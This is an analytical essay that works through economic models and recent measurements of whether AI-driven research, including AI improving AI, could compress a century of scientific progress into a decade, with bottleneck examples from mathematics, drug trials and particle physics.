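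In the conservative scenario, which does not assume that AI speeds up its own development, AI research effort grows fivefold a year and is about ten million times larger after ten years. In the aggressive scenario, which does assume this, effort grows 25-fold a year and is about a hundred trillion times larger after ten years. By comparison, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that making a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort.

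They also say that AI effort grows 600 times faster than human effort, which they get by dividing a yearly increase of 2,400 per cent by one of 4 per cent. The match with the earlier figure of 600 is a coincidence. Measured in doublings, AI effort grows about 80 times faster. The choice of measure affects their claim that total research labour would still grow far faster than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. AI effort would grow 24 per cent a year if the slowdown applied to the percentage increase, but if it applied to the number of doublings, AI effort would grow only 3.3 per cent a year, more slowly than human research effort has been growing.

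### Newer figures for AI effort

Algorithmic efficiency is the input with the clearest updated estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.55-fold a year, somewhat below the threefold rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for 2025 and almost exactly their conservative rate of 2.5. It is also close to the rate that Baily and colleagues gave for the years up to 2024.

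GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, however, and efficiency may improve at a different rate for stronger models. Cunningham and colleagues say a fuller account would include performance on practical tasks and how gains depend on the scale of training. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

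It is also uncertain how far better training lowers the cost of running a model. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a less favourable rule than the one in their main text. Under the footnote's rule, halving the running cost takes a fourfold rise in effective training compute. A tenfold rise would then make models about three times as cheap to run, and AI effort would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. At that rate, it would still grow a billionfold in ten years.

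Computing power depends heavily on spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation as the year before, or about 20 times as much after a decade. In their conservative scenario, computing power for running models rises a thousandfold over a decade, so buyers would have to spend about 50 times as much per year by the end of that period. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, they would have to spend nearly 500 times as much. Companies could pay for this out of revenue if AI earned enough, but supplies of chips and electricity would also have to grow.

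MacAskill and Moorhouse relied on a doubling time of about seven months for AI's time horizon on machine-learning tasks. Tadepalli, using METR's 2026 data on software and research tasks, gives a doubling time of four to seven months. The faster trend makes early parity more plausible but doesn't give a date for it.

### How large a rise would be enough

The idea production function implies that the rise in A over any period depends on the sum of L^λ over that period. For a century in a decade, this sum must be the same over ten years of fast growth as over a hundred years of ordinary growth. If effort normally grows at a rate n, the faster rate m has to satisfy

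e^(100λn) − 1 = (n/m) × (e^(10λm) − 1)

The left side of the equation represents the ordinary century and the right side the compressed decade. With λ = 1 and n = 0.04, the century contains about 1,340 years of research at today's level of effort, which must fit into ten years. β doesn't appear because both paths start and end at the same level of technology, so they face the same increase in difficulty. The dispute over how quickly ideas get harder to find therefore matters less here than one might expect.

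Solving for m gives these results:

| λ | Yearly growth in research effort | Rise over the decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0-fold | about 900-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.2-fold | about 2,700-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.3-fold | about 3,800-fold |
| 0.4 | 3.3-fold | about 155,000-fold |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75, so their figure of 600 corresponds to 2,700 in the table. Most of the difference comes from timing. They let effort jump 21.5-fold at the start, which makes progress ten times as fast immediately, and then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep it there. Ten years of that growth multiply effort by 29, for a total rise of about 620-fold. But the hundred years of 4 per cent growth they have to match multiply effort by 50, so their path needs a total rise of about 1,090-fold, close to the thousandfold figure they use later in the paper. A smooth path needs a higher final level because more of the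 effort arrives late. If all the extra effort arrived on the first day and then stayed constant, about 250-fold would be enough.

The conservative scenario's ten-million-fold rise in research effort is far above all of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would bring more than three hundred years of progress in the decade, and the equation above gives about 280. Even at λ = 0.4, the rise is about 65 times what a century of progress in the decade would require. The decade would bring less than a century of progress only if λ were below about 0.27.

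More pessimistic assumptions can eliminate that margin. Suppose algorithms improve 2.55-fold a year, training runs stop growing, the less favourable rule for running costs holds, and computing power for running models doubles each year. AI effort then grows 3.2-fold a year, or about 110,000-fold in a decade. That is still more than enough at λ = 0.75, but not enough at λ = 0.4.

A constant λ is itself a bold assumption. Research effort rose roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, and the conservative scenario extends the pattern from that period to a ten-million-fold rise. The work that is easy to divide among many researchers may run out long before effort grows that much, particularly if some experiments have to follow one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a function suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, which leaves out β and has growth rise with the logarithm of effort.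 Under this function, a ten-million-fold rise in effort increases growth from 1.5 to 19.6 per cent a year.

They consider this close enough to the 15 per cent they need that the case "no longer seems clear", especially with β put back. The result is weaker than it looks, because growth reaches 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6 per cent, which would still amount to some 70 years of progress in a decade.

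### Whether AI effort can replace human effort

All these calculations add AI effort to human effort as if the two were interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that, under the standard function, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. In his example, the function implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

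In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a "world" team in which tens of thousands of people voted on moves suggested by four strong players. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this example to show that smarter AI systems may be worth more than a count of copies suggests. It also shows that adding copies may help little if they lack an ability the work requires. The 25-fold growth rate counts copies of fixed ability, so it measures growth in research effort only once each copy can do a researcher's work.

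Tadepalli replaces the single quantity of effort with a set of tasks, some of which only people can do. He designed the model for AI research, but its logic applies more widely. As AI takes over tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and plentiful work on the automated tasks can partly make up for scarce work on the human ones. If AI can do a share s of the tasks, the most that research effort can rise above the level of the human researchers alone, even with unlimited computing power, is

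(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (1 − σ))

Here σ (sigma) measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. At zero it can't, and a project moves at the pace of its scarcest task. Tadepalli uses 0.61 for AI research. The table adds a lower value for comparison:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Highest possible rise, σ = 0.61 | Highest possible rise, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 62-fold | 10-fold |
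| 90 per cent | 370-fold | 27-fold |
| 95 per cent | 2,200-fold | 72-fold |
| 99 per cent | 134,000-fold | 720-fold |

With λ at 0.75, achieving a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to rise at least 250-fold if all the extra effort arrives at once, and about 2,700-fold if it grows smoothly. AI that could do 80 per cent of research tasks would therefore fall well short, however many copies ran. At 90 per cent and σ = 0.61, it could succeed only if nearly all the extra effort came at the start. At 99 per cent, it could raise effort by more than enough, unless the remaining tasks were as hard to work around as in the right-hand column.

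The conclusion therefore depends most on the assumption that AI fully replaces human effort. Changing λ from 1 to 0.4 raises the requirement about 170-fold, which the conservative scenario can still meet. But if people still do a tenth of the tasks, the possible rise falls from ten-million-fold to a few hundred-fold.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, reaches a similar conclusion for the whole economy. In its models, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", which can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the work of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for experiments and equipment, which raises their requirement to 10,000-fold. But in their formula, enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of anything else, so it has no ceiling.

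MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the objection about slow areas mainly by arguing that total progress is an average. In the twenty-field illustration, ten fields could run at twenty times their old speed while the other ten stood still, and total progress would still be ten times as fast. They concede in a footnote that productivity doesn't add up so simply, because a sector that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did when its output per worker rose. Their reply also depends on AI being able to do nearly everything in the ten fast fields.

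They expect it to. They define parity as AI systems being able to do "almost all" of the cognitive work in research, and they think it fairly likely that models will then surpass the best human researchers in every important cognitive field. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise considers it possible that automated research will far outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, provided artificial researchers become as capable as human ones. Noahpinion is less sure about the timing. AI seems to be improving more slowly at open-ended conceptual work than at other things, and people may still have to supply some of it. Noahpinion considers it unlikely that this will last much longer, but possible that it will last a long time.

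In Tadepalli's model with σ at 0.61, automating 99 per cent of tasks instead of 95 per cent raises the ceiling on research effort 62-fold. Near that ceiling, a developer would add more to research by automating one of the last human tasks than by running another million copies of the same model.

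## How fields speed one another up, AI research included

Results from one field often help in another, an effect the twenty-field illustration left out. Biologists spent decades working out protein shapes in the laboratory, and Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on their data. The company's genomics team then used AlphaFold to build AlphaMissense, which predicts whether a small genetic change is likely to cause disease. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Kohli (2026) looks for problems of this sort, whose solutions make it possible to solve many others. If AI speeds up many fields at once, each may gain further from the others' results. Some of those results also improve AI.

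### Combining ideas from distant fields

In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. The antibiotic halicin is a simple example, because it linked a well-known molecule to a well-known disease for the first time. Chemists had studied the molecule as a diabetes treatment and given up on it. A team at MIT then used deep learning to search a digital library of molecules and found that halicin kills drug-resistant bacteria.

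A set of n ideas contains n × (n − 1) / 2 possible pairs. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, a thousand make 499,500, and a million make about 500 billion. Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

People can examine very few of these pairs of ideas because each person knows only a small part of the ideas. As a field grows, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, a problem the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. He found that inventors in the United States were starting later, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. If a million ideas were split evenly among 1,000 fields and every researcher mastered one field, about 99.9 per cent of all pairs would join ideas from different fields, and no single researcher would know both ideas.

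Teams can partly solve this problem. Ten million researchers could form five million two-person teams, enough to cover every pair of fields ten times over. But they would have to leave their own work, learn each other's vocabulary and spend nearly all their time on combinations that produce nothing useful. An AI system trained on text from every field already has some knowledge of both fields in any pair. Kohli, who runs Google DeepMind's science programme and so has an interest in the claim, points out that almost nobody is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics.

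Most pairs are useless, since a random fact about beetles seldom helps with a random fact about bridges. Suppose one pair in ten million is useful, which leaves 50,000 useful pairs among the 500 billion. If checking a pair takes one working day, ten million researchers would need 200 years to check them all. Now suppose an AI system discards all but one pair in 10,000 and keeps 80 per cent of the useful ones. That leaves 50 million pairs to test, of which 40,000, or one in 1,250, are useful. The same researchers could test them all in a week if each test took a day, or in ten months if each took two months in a laboratory.

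The benefit depends on how well the system can tell promising pairs of ideas from useless ones. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, also describe science as a search through a huge number of combinations. They expect AI to help most where it has plenty of data, and people to keep an advantage where data are sparse. Data are often sparse for pairs of ideas from distant fields, because few people have tried anything similar.

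Materials science has plenty of data. Google DeepMind's GNoME system learned from about 48,000 known stable materials and proposed 2.2 million new ones. It predicted that 380,000 of these would be stable enough to be candidates for technology. Kohli equates these predictions with eight hundred years of scientific progress, but he acknowledges that laboratories still have to make and test the promising materials.

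Having more possible pairs of ideas therefore doesn't guarantee faster growth. Agrawal and his co-authors note that a model of combinations can trivially produce explosive growth, and they deliberately restrict theirs to more modest changes. They would call even a rise in economic growth from 2 to 4 per cent transformational. In Weitzman's model, possible combinations eventually outnumber those that researchers can develop, and growth then depends on how much effort goes into developing them. The history of research fits this view, since research productivity fell during the twentieth century even as the number of possible pairs rose enormously.

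### How progress elsewhere returns to AI

Advances in other fields can also increase the supply of AI research effort. Better algorithms get more work out of the same computers, and better chips do more calculations for the same money. New materials can improve chips, and cheaper energy lets companies run more of them. Companies can then put some of the extra research effort into algorithms, chips, materials and energy, which creates a feedback loop.

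Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop's strength by multiplying the strengths of its links. Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in materials makes chips 5 per cent better, the better chips raise AI research effort by 5 per cent, and that research improves materials by another 2 per cent. The loop then returns a fifth of the original improvement. Money also forms a loop, because a more capable model earns more revenue, which pays for more computers. Loops that share a starting point add to one another but run at different speeds. A company can install a better algorithm within days, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

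### The threshold for a self-sustaining loop

Cunningham's team calls an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computers. For this to happen, each doubling of research input must at least double the output. If a doubling yields less, each round of improvement is weaker than the one before.

The idea production function shows why. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. A is now the efficiency of their algorithms, and doubling it lets twice as many AI researchers run. Research effort then rises in proportion to A, so the function becomes

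growth rate of A = a × A^(λ − β)

The ratio λ / β is the number of times that output doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Growth speeds up if the ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Bloom's estimates for the whole economy, with λ at 0.75, give a ratio of only about 0.3, but software may be easier to improve.

In the table, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes twelve months. The loop above the threshold has a β of 0.5, so doubling the research input quadruples the output. The loop below it has a β of 1.5, so doubling the input raises the output by only 59 per cent. The last column keeps β at 1.5 but holds research effort constant, as if better algorithms did nothing for research. The figures are months per doubling:

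| Doubling of efficiency | Loop above the threshold | Loop below the threshold | No loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 17 | 34 |
| Third | 6 | 24 | 96 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 34 | 272 |
| Fifth | 3 | 48 | 768 |

In the middle column, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, whereas Good took it for granted that machines able to design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. Even this weak feedback loop shortens the fifth doubling from 64 years to four.

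The loop above the threshold can't continue as the formula implies, because all its future doublings would fit into about three and a half years. Cunningham and colleagues think such an acceleration could be temporary. Some algorithms are already close to a natural limit. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. AI may also improve only one part of the process. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45 per cent, and even making that step free would only halve the total.

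### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and his co-authors divide the AI research loop into three links. One is the return to research, which they estimate by comparing the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both roughly tripled each year in the data they use, so they put the return at 1. Another is the effect of efficiency on capability. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.

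The remaining link, from capability to research effort, is the hardest to measure. Cunningham's team calculates that each index point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent for a doubling of efficiency to double research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any gain from AI in engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out to about 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by about 48 per cent, or roughly 0.56 of a doubling. The researchers conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

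They call the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, which strengthens the conclusion. A given percentage gain in productivity on human tasks also raises research effort by a smaller percentage, because experiments need computers too. However, the 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point. The calculation also combines one model's score with staff reports about another, Claude Mythos Preview.

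The return to research matters just as much. Cunningham's team lists another estimate, in which efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled each year, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, and the loop would exceed it. But if the true productivity gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent, which is too little under either estimate. The finding is therefore a reasonable best guess that better data could overturn.

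The estimate covers only the loop through algorithms. In the fuller model, loops through revenue, computers and data would have to contribute the missing 0.44 or so. Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated how strong those loops are, partly because they expect them to be slower.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives a fourfold figure, from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that an earlier staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked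 the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before fully automating it.

Work records don't rely on self-assessment, but they have other flaws. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its systems. A typical engineer there was adding eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Code also has to be reviewed, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the limiting step at Anthropic.

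In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level called "leads", Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. That level accounted for 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work and did none of it with full autonomy.

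These shares don't measure how much faster the research goes. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the research would go 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower, because supervision takes time. Anthropic used AI to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges the risk of doing so and the lack of a standard method.

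OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal programming had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. The figure shows that OpenAI now considers this work worth far more of its computing power, but doesn't measure the discoveries that result. OpenAI also said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks.

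More direct evidence comes from tasks with a score. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. In another project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong one could do, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring rule.

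In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that such tests may not reflect how much of a real laboratory's work AI has automated. They propose also tracking measures such as how research spending is split between people and equipment.

### A test on unpublished research questions

Much research has no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tables could detect a change in the nature of its data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to write a paper. The agents couldn't look up the answers,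 and the original authors graded the agents' papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both graders found the agents' early hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own first ideas. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had dropped their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that the graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When Kirgis's team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the new agent spent its whole budget in just over two days and made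 many of the same mistakes.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew AI had written the work and had answered the same questions in their own way, so they may have been harsher than ordinary reviewers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had restricted its abilities in advanced AI research. Still, the faults were serious, and the AI reviewers found many of them too.

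Anthropic's successes are compatible with these failures because its agents had a score to improve and Kirgis's did not. The effect on the loop depends on how much AI progress comes from each kind of work. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with researchers enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents with poor judgement could still speed it up a great deal while people choose the direction. If progress depends more on knowing when to abandon an approach, human researchers will limit its pace for longer. Kirgis and his co-authors say they don't know how much of AI development at the leading companies depends on open-ended research.

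### Faster progress without a self-sustaining loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) measures the strength of AI's self-improvement loop with a number like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. A loop below this threshold still adds to progress. At a strength of 0.56, a 1 per cent improvement leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.31 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. The model implies that AI can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that rapid progress can occur without passing it, so fast progress is poor evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

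Many fields can speed up without a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI. Companies can pay for more computers, human researchers can improve the models, and chemists and engineers can use each new version. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario reaches a century of progress in a decade without the loop, though AI research effort grows much faster in the scenario that includes it.

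A self-sustaining loop could benefit some fields more than others, because it only needs AI to get better at AI research to keep going. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. Such an acceleration could speed up programming, mathematics and other work that computers can check, while progress in less orderly fields remained slow.

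## Why some fields speed up far more than others

How much a field gains from better AI depends on what else it is short of. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to work in biology, suggests asking of any piece of work "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?" He compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, where another pilot adds very little once there are more pilots than planes.

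He has in mind AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He doesn't think even this would transform the world within days, but he finds it just as implausible that it would add very little.

### Limits on the returns to intelligence

Of the five limits Amodei lists, the speed of the physical world probably affects the most fields. Experiments with cells, animals and machinery can be sped up only to a point, and researchers often need the result of one before they can plan the next. If ten experiments must run in sequence and each needs six weeks of cell growth, they take at least 60 weeks, even if the thinking in between takes no time.

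A lack of data can hold up a field even when it has plenty of clever people. Particle physicists have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them, and Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better with the same data. Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring its present state grow quickly. If the errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days.

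Human rules and habits are another limit. Many experiments would break laws or harm people, and societies sometimes hold back technologies that work, as Amodei thinks they have with nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, the laws of physics set limits. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

All of these limits except physical law can loosen over time. AI might help physicists build a larger accelerator, or help biologists learn from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals. Amodei therefore expects such limits to hold AI back at first, but expects AI to find ways around more and more of them later.

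### Jones's model of research tasks

Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, has turned Amodei's question into a model. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a set of tasks, and three quantities decide how much AI helps. The share of tasks that AI and other machines can do is γ (gamma). Their average productivity at those tasks is M. The strength of bottlenecks is θ (theta), which enters through this formula:

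rate of progress = a × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of each task, and a covers everything else, including how hard further progress has become. Suppose a project has two equally important tasks and one becomes 100 times as productive. If θ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and progress becomes about 50 times as fast. If θ is 0, it is a geometric mean, and progress becomes 10 times as fast. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, and progress nearly doubles. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the speedup disappears because only the weaker task counts. Jones considers only negative values of θ.

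A laboratory in the model has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines in whatever way brings the fastest progress. Compared with research done entirely by people, the same budget then buys progress that is faster by

(γ × C^(−b) + 1 − γ)^(−1/b), where b = θ / (θ − 1)

C is the number of times more work a dollar buys from machines than from people, and it rises in proportion to M. As M grows without limit, C^(−b) shrinks to zero, which leaves a ceiling that depends only on γ and θ:

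(1 / (1 − γ))^((θ − 1) / θ)

Suppose AI does half of the tasks perfectly and for free, and θ is −1. The harmonic mean of 1 and infinity is 2, so progress doubles even if people carry on exactly as before. But the laboratory no longer has to pay for the automated half. It can put that money into the other half, which doubles the output there and doubles progress again, making it four times as fast. If bottlenecks are absolute, perfecting half of the tasks does nothing by itself. Only the transfer of money helps, and progress doubles. (In *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, Jones gives 2 as the answer for θ at −1, because there he leaves out the transfer of money.)

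| Share of tasks AI does | Ceiling, absolute bottlenecks | Ceiling, θ = −1 | θ = −1, AI work 100 times as cheap as human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 75 per cent | 4 | 16 | 9.5 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 100 | 28 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 10,000 | 84 |

Tadepalli found the same ceiling for AI research, with σ equal to 1 / (1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. The last column shows that the ceiling matters mostly when AI does a modest share of the work. AI that is 100 times as cheap already comes close to the ceiling when it does 50 per cent of the work, and making it cheaper still would hardly help, but it is far from the ceiling when it does 99 per cent.

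Jones's own examples start from research as it is now. He assumes that machines of all kinds do half of the tasks and account for a third of spending, with θ at −1. If those machines became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI did only half of the machine tasks, and the rest still needed microscopes, centrifuges and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast with infinitely productive AI.

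Progress speeds up far more when AI also takes over work from people. If perfect machines took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress could be up to 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90 per cent, up to 225 times. The 225 is consistent with the 100 in the table because people now do only half of all tasks, so taking over 90 per cent of those would leave them with 5 per cent of the total. Research could then run at up to 400 times the speed of all-human research. Under Jones's assumptions, research today already runs at 1.78 times the all-human speed, and 400 divided by 1.78 is 225.

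Jones calls AI transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. If θ is −1, AI cannot do this until it can perform about half of the tasks people now do, however capable it is. Once it can perform 80 per cent of them, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as today to reach that speed.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The estimate of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, who examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found θ below zero in all of them and close to −1 in the median field. But they estimated these values from differences between human collaborators, not machines. A strong colleague may be unable to make up for a weak one for reasons that have little to do with whether abundant analysis can make up for scarce experiments.

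Jones also appeals to history. Inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. Telescopes and microscopes greatly improved human sight, but astronomers still don't know what dark matter is. This is good evidence that making one task nearly effortless doesn't produce explosive progress in research. It is weaker evidence about θ, because speeding up a task that makes up only a small part of research would have a limited effect even if bottlenecks were mild.

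Jones's model also measures progress per dollar, whereas people who talk about a century of progress in a decade care about years. A laboratory can spend what it saves on programming on more technicians, but no amount of money can shorten a five-year follow-up of patients. If a project's steps must happen in sequence and AI eliminates a share γ of the total time, the project finishes 1 / (1 − γ) times as fast. The column for absolute bottlenecks uses this formula, and it is often the better guide for slow experimental fields.

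### Mathematics and software

Jones expects the largest gains where nearly all of the work is thinking or happens on a computer. A mathematician needs no laboratory and little equipment, so the work mostly takes people's time, and the slowest step may be checking proofs. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. The referees spent years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. The full proof was published in 2006, and it took Hales and his collaborators until 2014 to finish a version that a computer could check line by line. If AI produced a thousand such proofs a year, human referees could not keep up. But AI can also help write proofs in a form that a program can check, which may remove this bottleneck and leave people to decide which theorems are worth having.

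Software is similar, except that it also has to work for its users. A program's automatic tests may run in minutes, but a company comparing two versions of a web page usually has to watch ordinary customers use them for a week or two. The largest AI training runs take months and can cost more than $100 million. These waits set a minimum time for some projects, though a company can run many of them at once.

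Errors matter in both fields. In his talk, Jones points out that getting 2 per cent of a real project wrong can ruin all of it. The same error rate on an exam would still earn an excellent score, because the marks simply add up. If a project has 50 essential steps and AI has an independent 98 per cent chance of getting each one right, it will get them all right only 36 per cent of the time. If only people can find the mistakes, checking becomes one of the tasks that limit the pace.

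### Drug development

A new drug has to pass through stages that depend on living bodies. Durations vary a lot from drug to drug, but these are typical:

| Stage | What happens | Rough length |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and preclinical work | Choosing a target, designing molecules, testing them on cells and animals | 5 years |
| Phase 1 | Tens of people, mainly to test safety and dose | 1.5 years |
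| Phase 2 | Up to a few hundred patients, to look for signs of benefit | 2.5 years |
| Phase 3 | Hundreds or thousands of patients, to compare the drug with existing treatment or a placebo | 2.5 years |
| Review | The regulator examines the results | 1 year |

If AI cut the first stage to nothing, the whole path would still take seven and a half years instead of twelve and a half, a speedup of about 1.7 times. Even that is optimistic, because the animal experiments in that stage can take months. Estimates of the cost of one approved drug run from about $1 billion to nearly $3 billion. Much of this pays for failures, since only around one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market.

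Amodei thinks clinical trials could be much shorter. Part of the delay is bureaucracy, but in his view most of it comes from having to test drugs that barely work. The usual rule for trial size supports his view. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, a trial needs about 16 / d² patients in each of its two groups, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal spread between patients. A trial of a weak drug, with a d of 0.1, needs about 1,600 patients in each group, while a trial of a drug that works five times as well needs about 64.

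Regulators cleared the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei argues that two would have been enough. He thinks about a year from start to finish is realistic for a drug that works very well. But the vaccines had advantages that most drugs lack. Infections were so common that the trials quickly collected enough cases, and governments paid companies to start manufacturing before the results were in. Even a drug with a strong effect still needs safety data. If a side effect affects one patient in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. And a treatment meant to prevent dementia twenty years later needs either a very long trial or an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome.

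Amodei nonetheless predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. His argument depends less on individual drugs than on general tools such as gene editing, genome sequencing and new kinds of microscope. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery of this kind a year, that together these discoveries drive more than half of progress in biology, and that AI could make them at least ten times as frequent. The same few scientists often make several of them, which suggests that talent matters more than luck or long experiments. Some also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a way of editing genes.

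The CRISPR story shows that people can overlook a great discovery for decades, but not how many others remain to be found, and Amodei calls his figures guesses. He is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments and new instruments need several rounds of trial and error. His forecast relies on running many projects in parallel. Even if each drug takes several years, ten times as many could arrive at the end of that time, provided there are enough patients, clinics and money.

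### Particle physics and fusion

In particle physics, a single experiment can take up much of a career. The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, was approved in 1994, circulated its first beams in 2008 and produced the evidence for the Higgs boson in 2012. The machine alone cost more than 4 billion Swiss francs. Its proposed successor would cost about 15 billion and start operating in the 2040s. Computers took over sifting the collision data long ago, but people still do a large share of the important tasks, according to the economist Bronwyn Hall, whom Jones cites.

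Suppose thinking makes up 30 per cent of the tasks in such a field and AI does all of it perfectly. With θ at −1, progress per dollar doubles. If thinking takes 30 per cent of the time, the field moves only 1.4 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to help dig tunnels and make magnets.

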